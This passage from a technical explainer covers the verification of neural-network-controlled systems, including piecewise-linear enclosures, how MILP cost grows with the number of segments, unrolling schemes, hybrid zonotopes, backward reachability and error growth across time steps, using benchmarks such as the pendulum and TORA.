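for some point $z$ in the piece. The product $(x-a)(b-x)$ is largest in the middle, where it equals $h^2/4$, so the gap is at most $Mh^2/8$. The tangent $t$ at the midpoint $m$ satisfies $f(x) - t(x) = \tfrac12 f''(z)(x-m)^2$. No point of the piece is farther than $h/2$ from $m$, so this gap is also at most $Mh^2/8$.

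With $n$ equal segments on a domain of width $w$, each piece has width $w/n$, and therefore

$$\text{gap} \le \frac{Mw^2}{8n^2}.$$

Doubling $n$ divides the limit by four, so reducing the error tenfold takes $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$ times as many segments. A domain twice as wide needs twice as many segments for the same gap. OVERT's tangent bounds do slightly worse than the formula because they must touch the curve at both ends of a region, which wastes one segment on a parabola.

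The table shows the largest gap between the sine and $n$ secants of equal width on two domains. The interval from 1 to 1.2 is the pendulum's range of angles at the first step. The interval from 0 to 2 is ten times as wide, and the range might grow to that width after many steps of a loose analysis. The sine is concave on both. Midpoint tangents leave almost the same gaps, except that a single tangent on the wide domain leaves a gap of 0.472. The last two columns give the number of 0–1 variables for both bounds together, first with OVERT's hat functions and then with the convex pieces and logarithmic codes from the previous section.

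| Segments per side | Gap on [1, 1.2] | Gap on [0, 2] | Variables, hat functions | Variables, convex pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0045 | 0.391 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.0011 | 0.122 | 8 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.0003 | 0.031 | 16 | 2 |
| 8 | 0.0001 | 0.008 | 32 | 3 |

One secant on the narrow domain is tighter than eight on the wide domain, where matching it would take 11. The pendulum's update multiplies the sine by 0.2, so a single secant at the first step adds an error of at most 0.0009 to the next angular velocity. The initial velocities span a range of 0.2, more than 200 times this error, so using more segments at that step would help little. On the wide domain, one secant can add an error of 0.078 to the velocity in a single step, and eight reduce this to 0.0016.

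The safety margin for rounding also limits how many segments are worth using. In OVERT's worked example, the margin of 0.01 is larger than the gap left by one secant on the narrow domain or by eight on the wide one, so in both cases reducing the margin would help more than adding segments.

### Equal spacing against spacing by curvature

The formula uses the largest curvature on the domain, but where the curve is straighter a longer segment leaves the same gap. To equalise the gaps, the segments near a point $x$ should have a width proportional to $1/\sqrt{|f''(x)|}$. When $n$ is not too small, the largest gap is then about

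$$\frac{1}{8n^2}\left(\int_a^b \sqrt{|f''(x)|}\,dx\right)^2,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are now the ends of the whole domain. For the sine from 0 to 2 the integral is 1.62. Equal spacing corresponds to a value of 2, so spacing by curvature lowers the gap by about a third, or gives the same gap with a fifth fewer segments. With only two secants, moving the breakpoint from 1 to 1.149 reduces the largest gap from 0.122 to 0.089. Between 1 and 1.2 the curvature hardly changes, and careful spacing gains only about 4 percent.

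The logarithms in OVERT's treatment of products are a very different case. On the domain from 0.01 to 1.01 the integral is $\ln 101 \approx 4.6$, and the formula gives 17 segments for a gap of 0.01, matching the earlier count, while equal spacing needs about 300. OVERT would need between 35 and 40 segments for the same gap, because it minimises the total area between the secants and the curve instead of the maximum gap. The area for a short segment of width $h$ is about $|f''|h^3/12$, so minimising the total makes the widths proportional to the inverse cube root of the curvature instead of the inverse square root. The segments near 0.01 are then longer than they should be for the smallest maximum gap.

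### What the extra variables cost

In the worst case, a solver has to try every combination of values for the 0–1 variables, and $k$ variables have $2^k$ combinations. With hat functions, going from four to eight segments on one concave region adds 16 variables and multiplies the number of combinations by 65,536. Solvers rarely come near the worst case, and the enclosure is only part of the query. The 25-step pendulum query also contains up to 1,250 variables for the controller.

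Sidrane and colleagues report that raising $n$ did not immediately make their MILPs harder to solve, and that solving time was much more sensitive to the 0–1 variables of the neural network than to those of the enclosures. This is an observation from their experiments. They give no systematic sweep over $n$, so the size of the difference is unknown. Their results on TORA, the cart with a rotating weight, do show a strong effect of the network. They verified it over the same 15 steps with three controllers, and computing the reachable sets took 232 seconds with 75 neurons and a little over 18 hours with 300.

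They do not explain the finding, but the benchmarks suggest a partial reason. In two of the four plants, TORA and the cruise control, the curved terms have little influence on the next state. TORA's update multiplies its only sine by 0.01, so even if the solver ignored the enclosure and allowed any sine value from −1 to 1, the cart's next velocity could vary by only 0.02. The cruise-control benchmark multiplies the square of each car's speed by 0.00002, so if the speed varies between 30 and 31, the squared term changes the next acceleration by at most 0.0012. By contrast, a relaxed ReLU whose input lies between −1 and 1 can output 0.5 when it should output 0, and the network's later layers may amplify that error. The solver can therefore rule out many branches without deciding which segment applies, but it has to decide whether many of the neurons are active.

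This reason does not apply to the other two plants. The pendulum multiplies its sine by 0.2 and the car multiplies its products by 0.2, so the choice of segment affects a single step more. Where the reason does apply, the finding reflects the plant more than enclosures in general.

### The 2 percent rule

In all their experiments, Sidrane and colleagues chose $n$ large enough to keep the maximum relative error between the function and its bound below 2 percent. For a sine with values near 1, this means a gap of about 0.02. Setting $h^2/8 = 0.02$ gives segments 0.4 radians long, or roughly 2.5 segments per radian. A single secant is enough between 1 and 1.2, where its error is about 0.5 percent. The two-segment sine in their worked example would exceed the 2 percent limit. Its upper bound, including the rounding margin, is 0.169 too high at a point where the sine is 0.841, an error of 20 percent.

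Taken literally, the rule becomes stricter near a zero of the function. On the domain from 0 to 2, five secants of equal width keep the gap just under 0.02, but near 0 the first secant is 2.6 percent below the sine, so the rule requires six. The logarithms have a zero inside their domain, at $x = 1$. Any secant that passes beneath the curve there has an unbounded relative error, and so does any bound with a rounding margin. Sidrane and colleagues do not say how they measured the error at such points.

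A limit on relative error also doesn't account for how much the error affects the plant's next state. A 2 percent error in a sine near 1 shifts the pendulum's next angular velocity by 0.004 but TORA's velocity by only 0.0002. Anyone verifying a new plant would do better to multiply the gap by its coefficient in the update and compare the result with the width of the current state set or the distance to the unsafe region.

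### Where the enclosure drives the cost

A limited search found no later study that systematically varies $n$ in closed-loop queries. Researchers still study how few pieces a given accuracy requires, as in *On the Minimum Number of Linear Pieces Required to Approximate Nonlinear Functions* (2026), but how the number of pieces affects solving time for a neural feedback system is a separate question.

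In *Polyhedral Enclosures*, Akinwande and colleagues provide the closest evidence by comparing two solvers that encode the controller identically and the plant differently. Their TORA results agree with the finding about network variables. OvertPoly needed 562 seconds with the competition's controller and about 2 seconds with a retrained controller of the same size. The plant was the same in both cases, so the network must have accounted for nearly all of the 562 seconds.

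In the unicycle benchmark, by contrast, the controller has 500 neurons, but only 5 of them needed a 0–1 variable, because the others were always on or always off. Even if 5 neurons needed one at each of the ten time steps in a query, the network would add only 50 variables. OVERTVerify still took 16,348 seconds, more than four times as long as OvertPoly. Akinwande and colleagues trained three more controllers, with 250, 500 and 1,000 neurons, and OVERTVerify was 4 to 7 times slower than OvertPoly on each. Since the network encoding was the same, the difference must come mainly from how the solvers handle $v\cos\theta$ and $v\sin\theta$.

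The number of 0–1 variables is only part of the explanation, though, since logarithmic codes cut OvertPoly's time on the unicycle by only 16 percent. Each logarithm and exponential in OVERTVerify's rewriting also adds continuous variables and a relaxation.

These cases suggest when extra segments are likely to be expensive:

- **Few undecided neurons.** The relevant number is how many neurons still need a 0–1 variable, so a wide controller on a narrow state set can count as a small network.
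- **Many products.** OVERT's rewriting adds two logarithms for each product. With 17 segments per side, hat functions use 68 variables for each logarithm, which makes 272 per time step for the logarithms in the car's two products. The smallest car controller has 100 neurons.
- **Wide domains.** Keeping the gap constant while the domain widens requires $n$ to grow in proportion to the width. The number of hat-function variables grows at the same rate, whereas logarithmic codes need only one more variable for each doubling.
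- **Long horizons.** Each time step adds another copy of the controller and of the enclosure, so the horizon alone does not change the balance between them. The balance shifts because the domains usually widen from step to step, and the later enclosures then need more segments.

Sidrane and colleagues note that more nonlinear terms bring more 0–1 variables and generally make a problem harder. For TORA and the car, they reduced the number of time steps and computed explicit reachable sets more often, so no single car query covered a long horizon.

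### Spending segments unevenly

Tangents should come first, because they add no 0–1 variables in a region where the curve bends one way. For the sine from 0 to 2, two secants with either two or eight tangents need one 0–1 variable if the solver uses convex pieces. Going from two tangents to eight reduces the gap above the curve from 0.124 to 0.008. The gap below stays at 0.122, so the extra tangents help only when a violation depends on overestimating the sine. OVERT uses the same $n$ on both sides, which makes sense for hat functions because tangents and secants then need the same number of variables.

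Segments can also go to the terms and time steps where they matter most. Let $c_i$ be the effect of an error in curve $i$ on the quantity under test, and let $M_i$ and $w_i$ be that curve's largest curvature and domain width. If the errors add up, the total is at most

$$\sum_i \frac{c_i M_i w_i^2}{8 n_i^2}.$$

For a fixed total number of segments, this sum is smallest when each $n_i$ is proportional to the cube root of $c_i M_i w_i^2$. Suppose the two sines in the table belong to two time steps with equal $c_i$, and the verifier has ten segments per side to divide between them. Using five for each gives a total gap of at most 0.020, while using two on the narrow domain and eight on the wide one gives at most 0.009.

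With logarithmic codes, however, doubling $n_i$ takes one extra variable no matter how large $n_i$ already is, so the verifier should keep doubling the segments of whichever curve currently contributes the largest error. In the example, the curve with the wide domain would reach eight segments before the curve with the narrow domain got its second.

Finding $c_i$ is difficult because an error at an early step passes through the plant and the controller at every later step, which may enlarge or shrink it. The coefficient in a single update is therefore only a first estimate. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande and colleagues estimate this effect with the gradient of the final bound with respect to each state. Their solver then splits the domain of the state with the largest estimated improvement, which refines every enclosure that depends on that state.

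They compared refining at later steps with dividing only the initial set, allowing 96 subproblems in both cases. On the unicycle, refining at later steps reduced the volume of the final reachable set from $7.39\times10^{-6}$ to $5.40\times10^{-6}$ and raised the time from 86 to 108 seconds. On the aircraft attitude benchmark, the volume fell by 40 percent and the time rose by 15 percent. The comparison changes only where the divisions go, so it is direct evidence that uneven refinement is worthwhile, although it uses linear relaxations on the GPU rather than a MILP.

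### A single segment per term

At the other extreme, a verifier can bound each nonlinear term with one plane below and one above, which needs no 0–1 variables for the plant. How loose the result gets depends on which terms the planes enclose. In the unicycle comparison from *Closing the Loop*, enclosing each product as a whole gave a reachable set about 3.3 times larger by volume than bounding its basic functions separately, but took 12.4 seconds instead of 88.3.

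Because the box has four dimensions, a factor of 3.3 in volume means that its sides were only about 35 percent longer on average. If the unsafe region is far away, that difference does not affect the verdict.

Akinwande and colleagues ran the term-by-term version twice, once with OVERT's bounds on the individual functions and once with the standard relaxations of a network verifier. The volumes differed by less than 2 percent and the times by 0.3 seconds. The results depended on whether the verifier split the products into simpler functions, and the source of the bounds on those functions made almost no difference.

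All three versions used straight bounds on undivided domains, so the experiment doesn't show how the gap or the time would change with $n$. It also doesn't show whether the fast version would have caught up if it had used the remaining 76 seconds on smaller domains. The formula for the gap suggests it might have, since halving a domain in every direction divides the error of a smooth term by about four.

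## How is a query built over many time steps?

The pendulum's safety property covers 25 time steps, but each enclosure covers only one. To check the whole property, a verifier copies the plant and controller constraints once per time step and uses each copy's output state as the next copy's input. This is called unrolling, and it would be easy if the plant were piecewise linear. Enclosures introduce a circular dependency, because each one needs a domain that covers the reachable states, which the query is meant to find.

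### Boxes that only set the domains

OVERT resolves this circular dependency by alternating, as described earlier, between enclosing the sine and computing a box around the states one step later. After many steps these boxes can be far too large to prove safety, but they can still serve as domains for the enclosures.

Suppose the pendulum's true range of angles at some step is 0.2 radians wide and the box is 0.4 radians wide. If the box were the final answer, its lowest angle could be 0.2 radians too low, which is almost the whole distance from vertical to the safety limit. The extra width does much less harm when the box is used only as a domain. With one secant, the limit on the gap rises from 0.005 to 0.02, which adds at most 0.003 to the error in the next angular velocity. The wider box also loosens the bounds on each neuron's input, which slows the solver but adds no error.

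The boxes are valid domains because each one contains every successor of every state in the box before it, starting from the initial set. A verifier could soundly add these boxes to the query as constraints, unlike arbitrary domains, because the one-step computations have already proved that no trajectory leaves them.

### Three ways to unroll the loop

Sidrane and colleagues use the word "concretise" for replacing the implicit description of a reachable set, as the solutions of a list of constraints, with explicit limits on each state variable. Their concrete scheme does this at every step:

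1. Take the initial set as the current box.
2. Enclose the plant's curved terms on the current box, and bound the inputs of the controller's neurons there.
3. Build a MILP with one copy of the plant and the controller, in which the starting state can be anywhere in the current box.
4. Minimise and maximise each state variable one step later. The results are the sides of the next box. Return to step 2.

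Each box requires solving two small optimisation problems per state variable, so the pendulum, with its angle and angular velocity, needs four per step. However, a box does not record which angles occur with which velocities, so each new box is computed partly from combinations that the system cannot reach.

The symbolic scheme keeps all the steps in one query:

1. Run the concrete scheme up to the step before last, and store the enclosure from each step.
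2. Build a MILP with one copy of the plant and the controller per time step, using the stored enclosures. Only the first state has to lie in a given box, the initial set.
3. Minimise and maximise each state variable at the last step.

The query keeps every intermediate state as a variable, so an angle and a velocity can occur together only if some trajectory of the simplified system produces both. Each extra step adds about the same number of variables and constraints. For the smaller pendulum controller, these are up to 50 binary variables and 200 inequalities for the neurons, plus the sine's enclosure and the update equations. Solving time can grow much faster than the query, because each extra step can multiply the number of neuron cases by up to $2^{50}$.

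The hybrid-symbolic scheme divides the horizon into intervals, such as 10, 10 and 5 steps for the pendulum:

1. Take the initial set as the starting box.
2. For an interval of $n$ steps, compute $n-1$ one-step boxes from the starting box and store the $n$ enclosures.
3. Build a symbolic query with $n$ copies from the same starting box, and use it to box the state at the end of the interval.
4. Make this tighter box the starting box for the next interval, and return to step 2.

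The table compares the schemes for the smaller pendulum controller over 25 steps.

| Scheme | Boxes | Optimisation problems | Most neuron variables in one problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 25 one-step | 100 | 50 |
| Hybrid-symbolic (10, 10, 5) | 22 one-step, two ten-step, one five-step | 100 | 500 |
| Symbolic, boxed at the last step | 24 one-step, one 25-step | 100 | 1,250 |

Each scheme computes one box per step, so the number of problems is the same and only their size changes.

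On the pendulum, the one-step boxes were too loose to prove that the angle stays above −0.2167. The hybrid scheme, with symbolic queries ending at steps 10, 20 and 25, proved it for both controllers. For the larger controller, which has two layers of 50 neurons, the one-step boxes took less than 4 minutes and the hybrid scheme took just under 12 minutes, so the 12 larger problems added roughly eight minutes. The two schemes use the same boxes for the first nine steps, and the hybrid proof relies on those boxes, so the one-step boxes must have failed at step 10 or later.

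Sidrane and colleagues say they concretise when the reachable set starts to get too large, but in their experiments they chose a fixed schedule for each plant.

| Plant | State variables | Steps | Symbolic queries end at | Optimisation problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 25 | 10, 20, 25 | 100 |
| TORA | 4 | 15 | 5, 10, 15 | 120 |
| Car | 4 | 10 | 5, 10 | 80 |
| Cruise control | 6 | 55 | 20, 40, 55 | 660 |

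The number of problems predicts running time poorly. The cruise control needed 6.6 times as many problems as the larger pendulum but took only 1.24 times as long. Longer symbolic queries don't always improve precision much. On the cruise control, they produced sets only modestly tighter than one-step boxes did, which Sidrane and colleagues attribute to the closed loop itself.

### Searching for a violation without computing the set

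To check only whether a property holds, a verifier can search directly for a violation instead of computing the reachable set. It does this by adding a constraint such as $\theta_t < -0.2167$ to the symbolic query. Sidrane and colleagues call this a feasibility problem.

The one-step boxes are still necessary because the enclosures need domains. At each step $t$, OVERT encloses the plant on the current box, solves a feasibility problem with $t$ copies of the closed loop starting from the initial set, and then computes the next one-step box. The 25-step pendulum query is therefore the last and largest of 25 queries. For the smaller controller, the whole procedure took 77 seconds, compared with 99 for the hybrid reachable sets. Although the one-step boxes were too loose to prove safety by themselves, the enclosures built on them were accurate enough for a proof.

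The difference was far greater on the largest TORA network, where the feasibility problems took less than 9 minutes and the reachable sets took more than 18 hours. Both procedures compute a similar number of one-step boxes, so nearly all of the 18 hours must have gone into the 24 problems that computed the three symbolic boxes, averaging about 45 minutes each. Sidrane and colleagues suspect the cause is an interaction between the controller's wide layers and optimising over the state variables.

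The property is also unusually easy to prove. It requires TORA's first state variable, $x_1$, to stay between −2 and 2 for 15 steps. The two variables that determine it follow

$$x_1' = x_1 + 0.1\,x_2, \qquad x_2' = x_2 - 0.1\,x_1 + 0.01\sin x_3 ,$$

where the prime marks the next step. Let $r = \sqrt{x_1^2 + x_2^2}$. Each step multiplies $r$ by at most $\sqrt{1.01}$, and the sine adds at most 0.01. From the initial set $r$ is at most 0.99, so after 15 steps it is at most 1.23. The property therefore holds for any controller, and the solver can rule out a violation while leaving almost every neuron undecided. The reachable set also includes the angle and speed of the rotating weight, which depend directly on the network's output, and to find their ranges the solver has to decide many neurons.

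The TORA result shows how much time a feasibility problem can save when the unsafe region is far away. It is weak evidence about properties that depend on the controller, where the pendulum's saving of about a fifth may be more typical. Sidrane and colleagues report a speedup of one to two orders of magnitude on all three TORA networks, but their times for the smallest, 232 and 79 seconds, differ only by a factor of about three. Feasibility problems were also faster on the other plants, though usually by less than a factor of ten.

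Explicit sets can be reused to check further properties with almost no extra computation, whereas without them each new property requires solving a new series of feasibility problems. In the car benchmark, the property was that the car reaches a small goal region within ten steps. The computed sets never touched the region, which proves that no trajectory reaches it in that time. This is unsurprising, since the car starts at a speed of about 1.5 and would have to average nearly 5 to get there.

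For long horizons, Sidrane and colleagues describe a hybrid version that occasionally replaces the initial set with a symbolic box to keep the feasibility problems short. They did not need it in their experiments.

### Choosing when to concretise

A user with a new plant does not know in advance how many time steps a symbolic query can cover before it becomes too slow. In *TTT*, Sidrane and Tumova (2024) propose finding this limit during the analysis, an approach they call temporal refinement. The user sets a time budget, and the algorithm runs in two phases.

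In the search phase, it runs symbolic queries of length 1, 2, 3 and so on, each starting from the initial set. After each query it updates its estimate $t_{\text{est}}$ of the time per step, which is the largest seen so far. It then assumes that a query of $m$ steps takes $m\,t_{\text{est}}$. If the next query has $b+1$ steps, finishing the analysis would take

$$(b+1)\,t_{\text{est}} + (n-b-1)\,t_{\text{est}} = n\,t_{\text{est}},$$

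where $n$ is the horizon. The search continues while this is less than the remaining budget. The estimate does not depend on $b$, so the search stops only because the budget has shrunk or the measured time per step has risen.

The jump phase then covers the remaining steps with symbolic queries of nearly equal length, none longer than the longest query from the search. If the search ends at step 10 of 25, the 15 remaining steps need two jumps, of 8 and 7 steps. The boxes come at steps 10, 18 and 25, while OVERT's schedule leaves a last query of only five steps. With an unlimited budget, the search covers every step, and every box comes from a symbolic query that starts at the initial set.

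Sidrane and Tumova tested the method on four of OVERT's benchmarks with OVERT's own enclosures. They measured the error by dividing the total volume of the computed boxes by that of boxes around a million simulated states, so a ratio of 1 would be perfect. These are the results for the two smaller car controllers.

| Car controller | Measure | One-step boxes | Hand-chosen schedule | Temporal refinement |
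|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 neurons | Time | 10.3 s | 400 s | 117 s |
| 100 neurons | Volume ratio | 37.7 | 4.90 | 3.89 |
| 200 neurons | Time | 11.1 s | 378 s | 131 s |
| 200 neurons | Volume ratio | 37.9 | 5.29 | 4.43 |

The differences in side length are smaller. For the 100-neuron controller, the total side length of the boxes was 88 percent too large with one-step boxes, 31 percent with the hand-chosen schedule and 28 percent with temporal refinement. The gain over the hand-chosen schedule is mainly in speed. This gain was smaller on the pendulum and TORA, where temporal refinement took 21 and 24 percent less time for about the same error. Sidrane and Tumova don't explain why a schedule found during the run is faster than one chosen in advance. A likely reason is that the search gives tight boxes for the early steps, which leaves fewer undecided neurons in the later queries.

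The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because it was run with several budgets and the runs that matched or beat the hand-chosen schedule were picked. A user has to choose one budget, and a larger budget does not always give a smaller error. The assumption that solving time grows in proportion to query length is also rough, since the time can grow exponentially. To limit overruns, the algorithm stops slow queries early and shortens the jumps that follow. The boxes stay sound because their sides are still the solver's dual bounds.

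The branch-and-bound method from *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande et al.) lengthens a query only after a check fails. It computes one-step boxes by default and uses a symbolic computation only to tighten the set at the step where the check failed. If the solver splits the states at some step into smaller cells, it recomputes the boxes for all later steps separately from each cell. The bounds for a cell hold only for trajectories that pass through it, so the check succeeds only if every cell passes.

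### Carrying the set as a hybrid zonotope

A box is a poor shape for most reachable sets, because a ReLU controller can bend them or fold them into several pieces. A hybrid zonotope can represent such shapes exactly, provided that their sides are flat. It is the set of points

$$x = c + G^c\xi^c + G^b\xi^b \quad\text{with}\quad A^c\xi^c + A^b\xi^b = b,$$

where each entry of $\xi^c$ lies between −1 and 1 and each entry of $\xi^b$ is either −1 or 1. For example, $x = \xi^c + 2\xi^b$ describes the two separate intervals from −3 to −1 and from 1 to 3. Fixing the binary entries leaves a single convex piece, so $k$ of them can describe up to $2^k$ pieces.

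Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes*, compute the exact reachable sets of a plant with a ReLU controller. The plant is linear, so it needs no enclosure. Applying a linear map or a ReLU to a hybrid zonotope gives another hybrid zonotope. This holds for the ReLU because its output is the union of a part where the neuron is on and a part where it is off. To check safety, they intersect the reachable set with the unsafe region and solve a MILP to determine whether the intersection is empty.

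The exact description can grow exponentially with the number of undecided neurons. Each one splits the set in two and then joins the halves, and each half keeps its own copy of all the binary entries, so a set with $k$ binary entries ends up with $2k+1$. Ten undecided neurons in a row turn a set with no binary entries into one with 1,023, while the usual MILP encoding would need ten. In return, Zhang and Xu's formulation has the tightest possible convex relaxation, and they propose ways to simplify the sets with some loss of accuracy.

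Hybrid zonotopes can also carry the sets of a nonlinear plant, as Siefert, Bird and colleagues (2023) show in *Reachability Analysis Using Hybrid Zonotopes and Functional Decomposition*. They avoid the circular dependency by choosing one domain for the whole analysis:

1. Choose ranges for the states and control inputs that should cover everything the system will do.
2. Split the plant into functions of one or two variables, and build a hybrid zonotope that contains every triple of state, input and next state in those ranges.
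3. Build another that contains every pair of state and controller output, and combine the two into a set of pairs of state and next state.
4. At each time step, keep only the pairs whose first state lies in the current reachable set. Their second states form the next reachable set.

The verifier builds the enclosure once and reuses it at every step. The result is sound only if each reachable set lies inside the chosen domain, because step 4 silently drops any state outside it. A fixed domain must also be wide. One example approximates the sine from −4 to 4 with 20 equal segments, with a gap of up to 0.02. For the pendulum's first step, OVERT needs only one secant to keep the gap below 0.005.

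Siefert and colleagues show that the description of the reachable set, a hybrid zonotope, grows linearly with time. The symbolic scheme grows in the same way, since each step adds another copy of the closed loop's constraints and binary entries. The hybrid zonotope is in effect a symbolic query that has not yet been solved. Building it takes little computation, but finding the set's extreme angles or comparing it with an unsafe region requires solving a MILP over all the accumulated steps.

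### Working backwards from the unsafe states

Forward analysis usually becomes harder towards the end of the horizon, when the sets are wider and more neurons are undecided. A verifier can skip the last steps by working backwards from the unsafe region. For the pendulum, one backward step needs no enclosure, because the next angle is $\theta + 0.1\,\omega$. The states at step 24 that lead to a violation at step 25 are exactly those with $\theta + 0.1\,\omega < -0.2167$. If the forward set at step 24 contains no such state, the verifier doesn't have to compute step 25. A second backward step involves the sine and the controller.

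*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) combines forward and backward analysis for nonlinear plants, dividing the horizon into $F$ forward steps and $B$ backward steps. The system avoids the unsafe region if no forward set up to step $F$ touches the region and the set at step $F$ contains no state that could enter it within $B$ more steps. Any error in the backward set must make it larger, because it has to include every state that could enter the region in those $B$ steps.

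The circular dependency is worse in this direction. A forward analysis starts from a known initial set, whereas a backward step needs an enclosure on the set of predecessors, which is unknown. Akinwande and colleagues begin with the system's whole operating range and shrink it:

1. Enclose the plant and encode the controller on the current range.
2. Minimise and maximise each state variable, subject to the next state lying in the target region.
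3. Take the resulting box as the new range, and return to step 1 until the volume shrinks by less than about 1 percent or ten rounds have passed.

Each round is sound because every predecessor in the old range satisfies the constraints and so lies in the new box. The smaller range allows a tighter enclosure in the next round. For backward sets over five steps, this refinement cut the volume by a factor of about 4 on TORA and the unicycle, and by about 200 on the six-dimensional aircraft attitude benchmark, where the sides became about 2.4 times shorter on average. *Hybrid Zonotope-Based Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems* (2023) also computes and refines backward sets for nonlinear plants, but represents them as hybrid zonotopes instead of boxes.

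To prove that the system reaches a goal, FABRIC needs a backward set from which every trajectory must reach it, so errors must now make the set smaller. The method that worked best samples states from the larger set, keeps those whose successors all land in the goal, and fits the largest box among them. FABRIC uses the box only after a forward query confirms it.

A backward step generally takes more computation than a forward one, so Akinwande and colleagues keep at least three quarters of the steps forward. For the unicycle's 50 steps, they use 47 forward steps and 3 backward steps. They split the forward steps into four queries of ten steps and one of seven. The table gives times in seconds for the largest controllers. Their earlier forward-only method checks both properties in one run, while FABRIC needs a separate run for each.

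| Benchmark | Forward only, both properties | FABRIC, avoid | FABRIC, reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 3.3 | 8.9 | 16.7 |
| Unicycle | 2,928 | 409 | 385 |
| Aircraft attitude | 7,223 | 4,182 | 10,659 |

On the unicycle, FABRIC was 3.7 times faster than the forward-only run even when it proved both properties. The backward steps replaced only the last 3 of 50 steps, so if the forward-only run treated the earlier steps in the same way, it spent most of its time on those three. On the attitude benchmark, FABRIC was faster for the avoid property alone but took about twice as long for both. On TORA, forward analysis takes only seconds, and the backward step just adds time. Akinwande and colleagues chose the split for each plant in advance, much as Sidrane and colleagues chose their schedules, and have not yet automated the choice.

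## How does enclosure error grow from step to step?

At the pendulum's first step, replacing the sine with one segment on each side changes the next angular velocity by at most 0.0009. This error may matter after 25 steps, even though it looks harmless beside the 0.2167 radians of overshoot that the safety limit allows. The closed loop carries each error forward and may enlarge it, and the verifier adds more error every time it replaces a reachable set with a box. Euler's method adds another error, the difference between the discrete equations and the continuous pendulum, which does not appear in any solver output.

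### Carrying the gap forward

Let $F$ be the closed-loop update, with the plant and the controller combined. Take two trajectories from the same initial state, $x_t$ in the original system and $\hat x_t$ in the simplified one, and let $e_t$ be the distance between them. The simplified system moves from $\hat x_t$ to $F(\hat x_t)$ plus an error of at most $\varepsilon$. Suppose $F$ never leaves two states more than $L$ times as far apart as they were before, which makes $L$ a Lipschitz constant of $F$. Then

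$$e_{t+1} \le L\,e_t + \varepsilon .$$

Since $e_0 = 0$, the first errors are at most $\varepsilon$, then $\varepsilon(1+L)$, then $\varepsilon(1+L+L^2)$. After $T$ steps the sum is

$$e_T \le \varepsilon\left(1 + L + \dots + L^{T-1}\right) = \varepsilon\,\frac{L^T-1}{L-1} .$$

For the pendulum's 25 steps, this gives about $98\,\varepsilon$ at $L = 1.1$ and $9.3\,\varepsilon$ at $L = 0.9$. At $L = 1$, the errors add up to $25\,\varepsilon$. For $L < 1$, the total never exceeds $\varepsilon/(1-L)$ over any horizon. With $\varepsilon = 0.0009$, the bound is 0.008 for $L = 0.9$, 0.09 for $L = 1.1$, and 0.42 for $L = 1.2$, which is almost twice the permitted overshoot.

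These limits are usually far too high, and the pendulum shows why. We measure the distance between two states by the larger of their differences in angle and velocity. If both differences equal $d$, the next angles differ by $1.1d$. The torque does not appear in the angle equation, so no controller can bring $L$ below 1.1 in this measure.

Now take a specific controller, $u = -\theta - \omega$, which a ReLU network can compute exactly. Near vertical, where $\sin\theta \approx \theta$, the closed loop is

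$$\begin{pmatrix}\theta_{t+1}\\ \omega_{t+1}\end{pmatrix} = A\begin{pmatrix}\theta_t\\ \omega_t\end{pmatrix}, \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.1\\ -0.6 & 0.2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues of $A$ are 0.916 and 0.284, so deviations from vertical eventually shrink by about 8 percent per step. A velocity error changes the angle $k$ steps later by that error times the top right entry of $A^k$, and these entries add up to 1.46 over 25 steps. The sine's gap can therefore shift the final angle by about $1.5\,\varepsilon$, while the recurrence gives a bound of $98\,\varepsilon$.

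The recurrence is so loose because it bounds the error as if every error pointed in the worst direction at every step. In the real loop, an angle error produces a torque that pushes back against it. A global constant also has to cover the steepest region of the ReLU network, which the pendulum may cross in a single step or never enter.

Interval methods for continuous time have a similar formula, with a rate that need not be positive. In their work on splitting reachable sets, Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, prove that the distance between a computed box and a true trajectory at time $t$ is at most

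$$e^{ct}\,w_0 + \frac{\ell\,(e^{ct}-1)}{c}\,\varepsilon$$

when there are no disturbances. Here $w_0$ is the initial distance, $\varepsilon$ the error in the bounds on the network's output, $\ell$ the plant's sensitivity to the control input, and $c$ the contraction rate. They compute $c$ only over the region that contains the boxes. If $c$ is negative, the first term dies out and the second levels off at $\ell\varepsilon/|c|$.

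Finding $c$ for a large network is hard, so they also prove a simpler upper limit, which is the plant's own rate plus $\ell$ times a Lipschitz constant of the network bounds. For the pendulum with the controller above, this gives $2 + 8 \times 2 = 18$, whereas the closed loop's own rate in the same norm is 1. Adding the constants assumes that the torque can only enlarge errors, but the torque is what makes them shrink.

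### Boxes that grow around a shrinking set

The second source of error, the wrapping effect, exists even if the plant is linear and needs no enclosure. *Implementation and improvements of affine arithmetic*, by Rump and Kashiwagi, illustrates it with a unit square rotated by 45 degrees. The smallest box with sides parallel to the axes that contains the rotated square is $\sqrt2$ times as wide as the square. If the system rotates every state by 45 degrees at each step and the verifier boxes the result each time, the width of the box grows by a factor of $\sqrt2$ per step. After eight steps the real square is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide as the square.

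When a rotating set is enclosed in a new box at every step, smaller steps produce more error over the same total rotation. Rotating a square by an angle $\varphi$ multiplies the width of its enclosing box by $\cos\varphi + \sin\varphi$. A full turn in 360 steps of one degree multiplies the width by about 480, and the factor approaches $e^{2\pi} \approx 535$ as the steps shrink further. In *TORA*, the cart with a rotating weight, the first two state variables rotate by about 5.7 degrees per step. If the small sine term is left out, one-step boxes widen by 10 percent per step, so a range of 0.1 grows to 0.42 after 15 steps, while the true range is 0.12.

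Shortening the time step in Euler's method reduces the total error only if the error added per step falls faster than the step length, because halving the step doubles the number of steps. *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets* (2022) presents an algorithm that shortens the step until the total error is small enough. This works only because the algorithm never propagates a previously simplified set.

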